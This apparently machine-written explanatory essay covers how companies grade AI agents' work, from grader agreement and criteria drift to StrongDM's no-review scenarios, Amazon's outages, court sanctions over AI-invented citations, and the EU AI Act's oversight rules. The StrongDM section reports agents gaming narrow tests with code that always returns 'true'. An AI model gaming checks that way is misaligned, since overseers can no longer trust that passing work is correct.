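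For the rest, someone has to settle the grade and write down why. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a third reviewer read the first two reviewers' reasons and decided all 604 disagreements. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* had its two graders discuss any item they scored at least two points apart, then record a joint score with a reason. The paper also tracked one-point differences, in case one grader was always stricter. Discussion is quicker to arrange, but a junior bookkeeper may give in to a senior one, so a third person is safer for decisions about money.

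Some differences remain because reasonable people want different things. Goldfarb and colleagues pass these to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree, though they concede that a single final label hides real ambiguity. At the company, the finance director can decide about early payments, since discussion between bookkeepers won't reveal a correct answer.

*FinProBench* (2026), a test of agents on financial work, rewords or removes criteria that have low agreement among graders. Rewording is the better first step. For example, graders find it hard to agree on whether an agent's question on the exceptions list is clear enough, but a company that drops that criterion will end up with unclear questions.

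The invoices and their settled grades then form the reference set. The company can use it to train a new reviewer, test an LLM judge or compare two models against the same standard. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test questions the same from round to round and replace the others as the subject changes. They lock the core questions before each run and keep the whole set private so that AI developers can't prepare for it.

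They also settle the standards before adjusting the automated judge, because otherwise they could end up changing the standards to suit it.

Their calibrated judge was far better at spotting bad sources than Claude Code was without the experts' standards, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.03. They conclude that a capable model can't replace expert input. But Claude Code had to invent its own standards from a short task description, and the researchers scored it against the experts' definition of a bad source, which it hadn't been given. The result is good evidence that a model won't guess a company's standard. It doesn't show how well Claude Code would have done with that definition.

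### Why criteria change once people see the work

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people often can't settle their criteria before the agent starts, a problem they named "criteria drift". They had nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

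Two participants, for example, had required every name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. Two others banned hashtags but meant different things. One wanted the model to leave out "#Nike", while the other wanted it to write "Nike" instead. One participant said of such decisions, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

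Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find their criteria. The study was small, each session with the tool lasted at most 40 minutes, and the model was GPT-3.5. A better model would make different mistakes, but it wouldn't obviously help people know their own standards in advance.

Newer methods build this change into the process. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during a model's training as new weaknesses appear. Many of the added criteria required evidence or penalised padding. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a language model tries to predict the comments that experts would write on a document, then revises its criteria where the predictions fail. Both methods show that a first list of criteria is usually incomplete, but because software makes the revisions, they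 don't show how people change their minds. Skipped criteria are a simpler sign that a list needs work. In *BIABench*, the expert skipped 13 of the 105 criteria in at least half of the runs where they appeared, for example because a criterion referred to a constraint that nobody had set.

Drift can mean that people have learned what they want, or that they have got used to what the agent does. The practitioners who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have done either. Suppose reviewers at the invoice company find six errors in 100 invoices, and four of them are early payments. If the company then decides that early payments are fine, its error rate drops from 6% to 2% although the agent hasn't changed.

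That may be the right decision, but someone reading the monthly figures needs to know about it. The company should record the old wording, the new wording, the date, the invoice that prompted the change and the person who approved it. It should also grade the reference set under both versions to see how much of any improvement comes from the new rule.

### How teams with working agents judge quality

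Few teams seem to do all this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Fifteen teams had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on feedback, monitoring and comparing how different versions did with real users. Teams in several fields had settled on a routine similar to the one above, starting with a few expected answers and adding cases from real use after an expert had reviewed them.

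In the survey, 74% said that people check the agent's outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question. They could choose several methods, so their answers don't show which one a team relies on most, although the paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation.

People had good reasons to check agents' outputs themselves. One team, whose agent helped obtain insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. Interviewed teams that used an LLM judge sent experts its uncertain verdicts and a random sample of its confident ones.

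These results date from 2025, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The results are therefore better evidence about supervised agents than about loops that run all night.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and found ten ways of evaluating products, including "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges it by feel. They defend vibe checks as a sensible response to unpredictable output. That is fair for finding new kinds of error, but vibe checks work poorly for comparing this month's results with last month's. Many teams also had results they couldn't act on, because they didn't know whether the prompt, the retrieved data or the model was at fault. Replaying failures with one change at a time can help identify the cause.

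### Whether anyone has to read the work

A company with good criteria and a hidden reference set might ask why people should still look at individual results. StrongDM, a security software company, decided that they shouldn't. Its technology chief described the approach in February 2026 in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). Under its rules, people must not write or review code.

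People at StrongDM instead write specifications and scenarios that describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. The agents had learned to pass narrow tests with tricks such as code that always returns "true", so the team often keeps the scenarios outside the code that agents can edit. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs. The team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. A person still has to decide whether that share is high enough.

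The design fits the evidence on hidden tests. But McCarthy gives no defect rates, no record of incidents and no comparison with reviewed code. The scenarios also rely on a language model as a judge, and such models judge poorly when the evidence isn't in what they read. Willison, who had seen a demonstration, compares the approach to a "dark factory", where nobody needs the lights on. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

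Amazon is the usual example on the other side, but the facts are disputed. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that, according to an internal email, senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*).

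Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice-president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems. None of these reports shows whether incidents became rarer afterwards, so Amazon's case is weak evidence that sign-off works. Amazon says the one incident that involved AI started with stale data in a wiki. A senior engineer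 who trusted that wiki might also have approved the change.

Neither company has published results that could settle the dispute. Part of the disagreement also comes from expecting sign-off to serve two purposes. Sign-off is an unreliable way to find errors, since reviewers miss many of them. But it also establishes in advance who has to explain and fix a failure, which a hidden test can't do.

The invoice company can get this benefit without a signature on each of 1,000 payments. The finance director can sign the acceptance standard, including the error rate the company will tolerate, and the accounts manager can sign each month's result after seeing the sample and the exceptions. The company can then limit individual approval to large or unusual payments. The signatures are meaningful only if both people can also stop the agent.

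### Who answered when nobody had checked

Courts have dealt with people who signed AI-generated work without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who signed the filing hadn't written it and, according to the court's opinion, had reviewed it for style but hadn't read the cases. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court had questioned whether they existed.

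Courts have since imposed harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. She thought fines were too weak a deterrent.

Consultants have also had to answer to their clients. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after the government published the report. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of generative AI, and the government said the recommendations hadn't changed.

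In all three cases, the people or firm that delivered the work paid for the failure, and the developer of the AI model didn't. The cases concern documents that people had prepared with AI, so they don't settle who bears the loss if a company's unattended agent pays a fraudster. That may depend on the company's contracts with its bank and its software supplier. But the company would be unwise to expect to be excused because an agent made the payment.

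### The EU AI Act and NIST

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
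- stop the system

The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

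Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since wrong AI advice still misled the trained doctors in Pakistan.

"High-risk" covers two groups of AI systems. The first is systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring of individuals and parts of law enforcement. The second is systems that serve as safety components of products already under EU safety rules, such as lifts, or that are such products themselves, such as some medical software. Paying company invoices isn't on the list, but an agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

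These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The National Law Review reported that the amending law entered into force in July 2026.

The United States has started work on standards for agents, but this work has not produced binding rules so far. In February 2026, NIST, the federal standards institute, published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It plans to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions by 2 April. It also planned meetings from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

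The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early, because the resulting standards could influence what customers and supervisors demand. Standards for identity and permissions would help the invoice company prove which agent sent a payment and who authorised it. The announcement doesn't set an acceptable error rate for any kind of work, so the company still has to choose its own.
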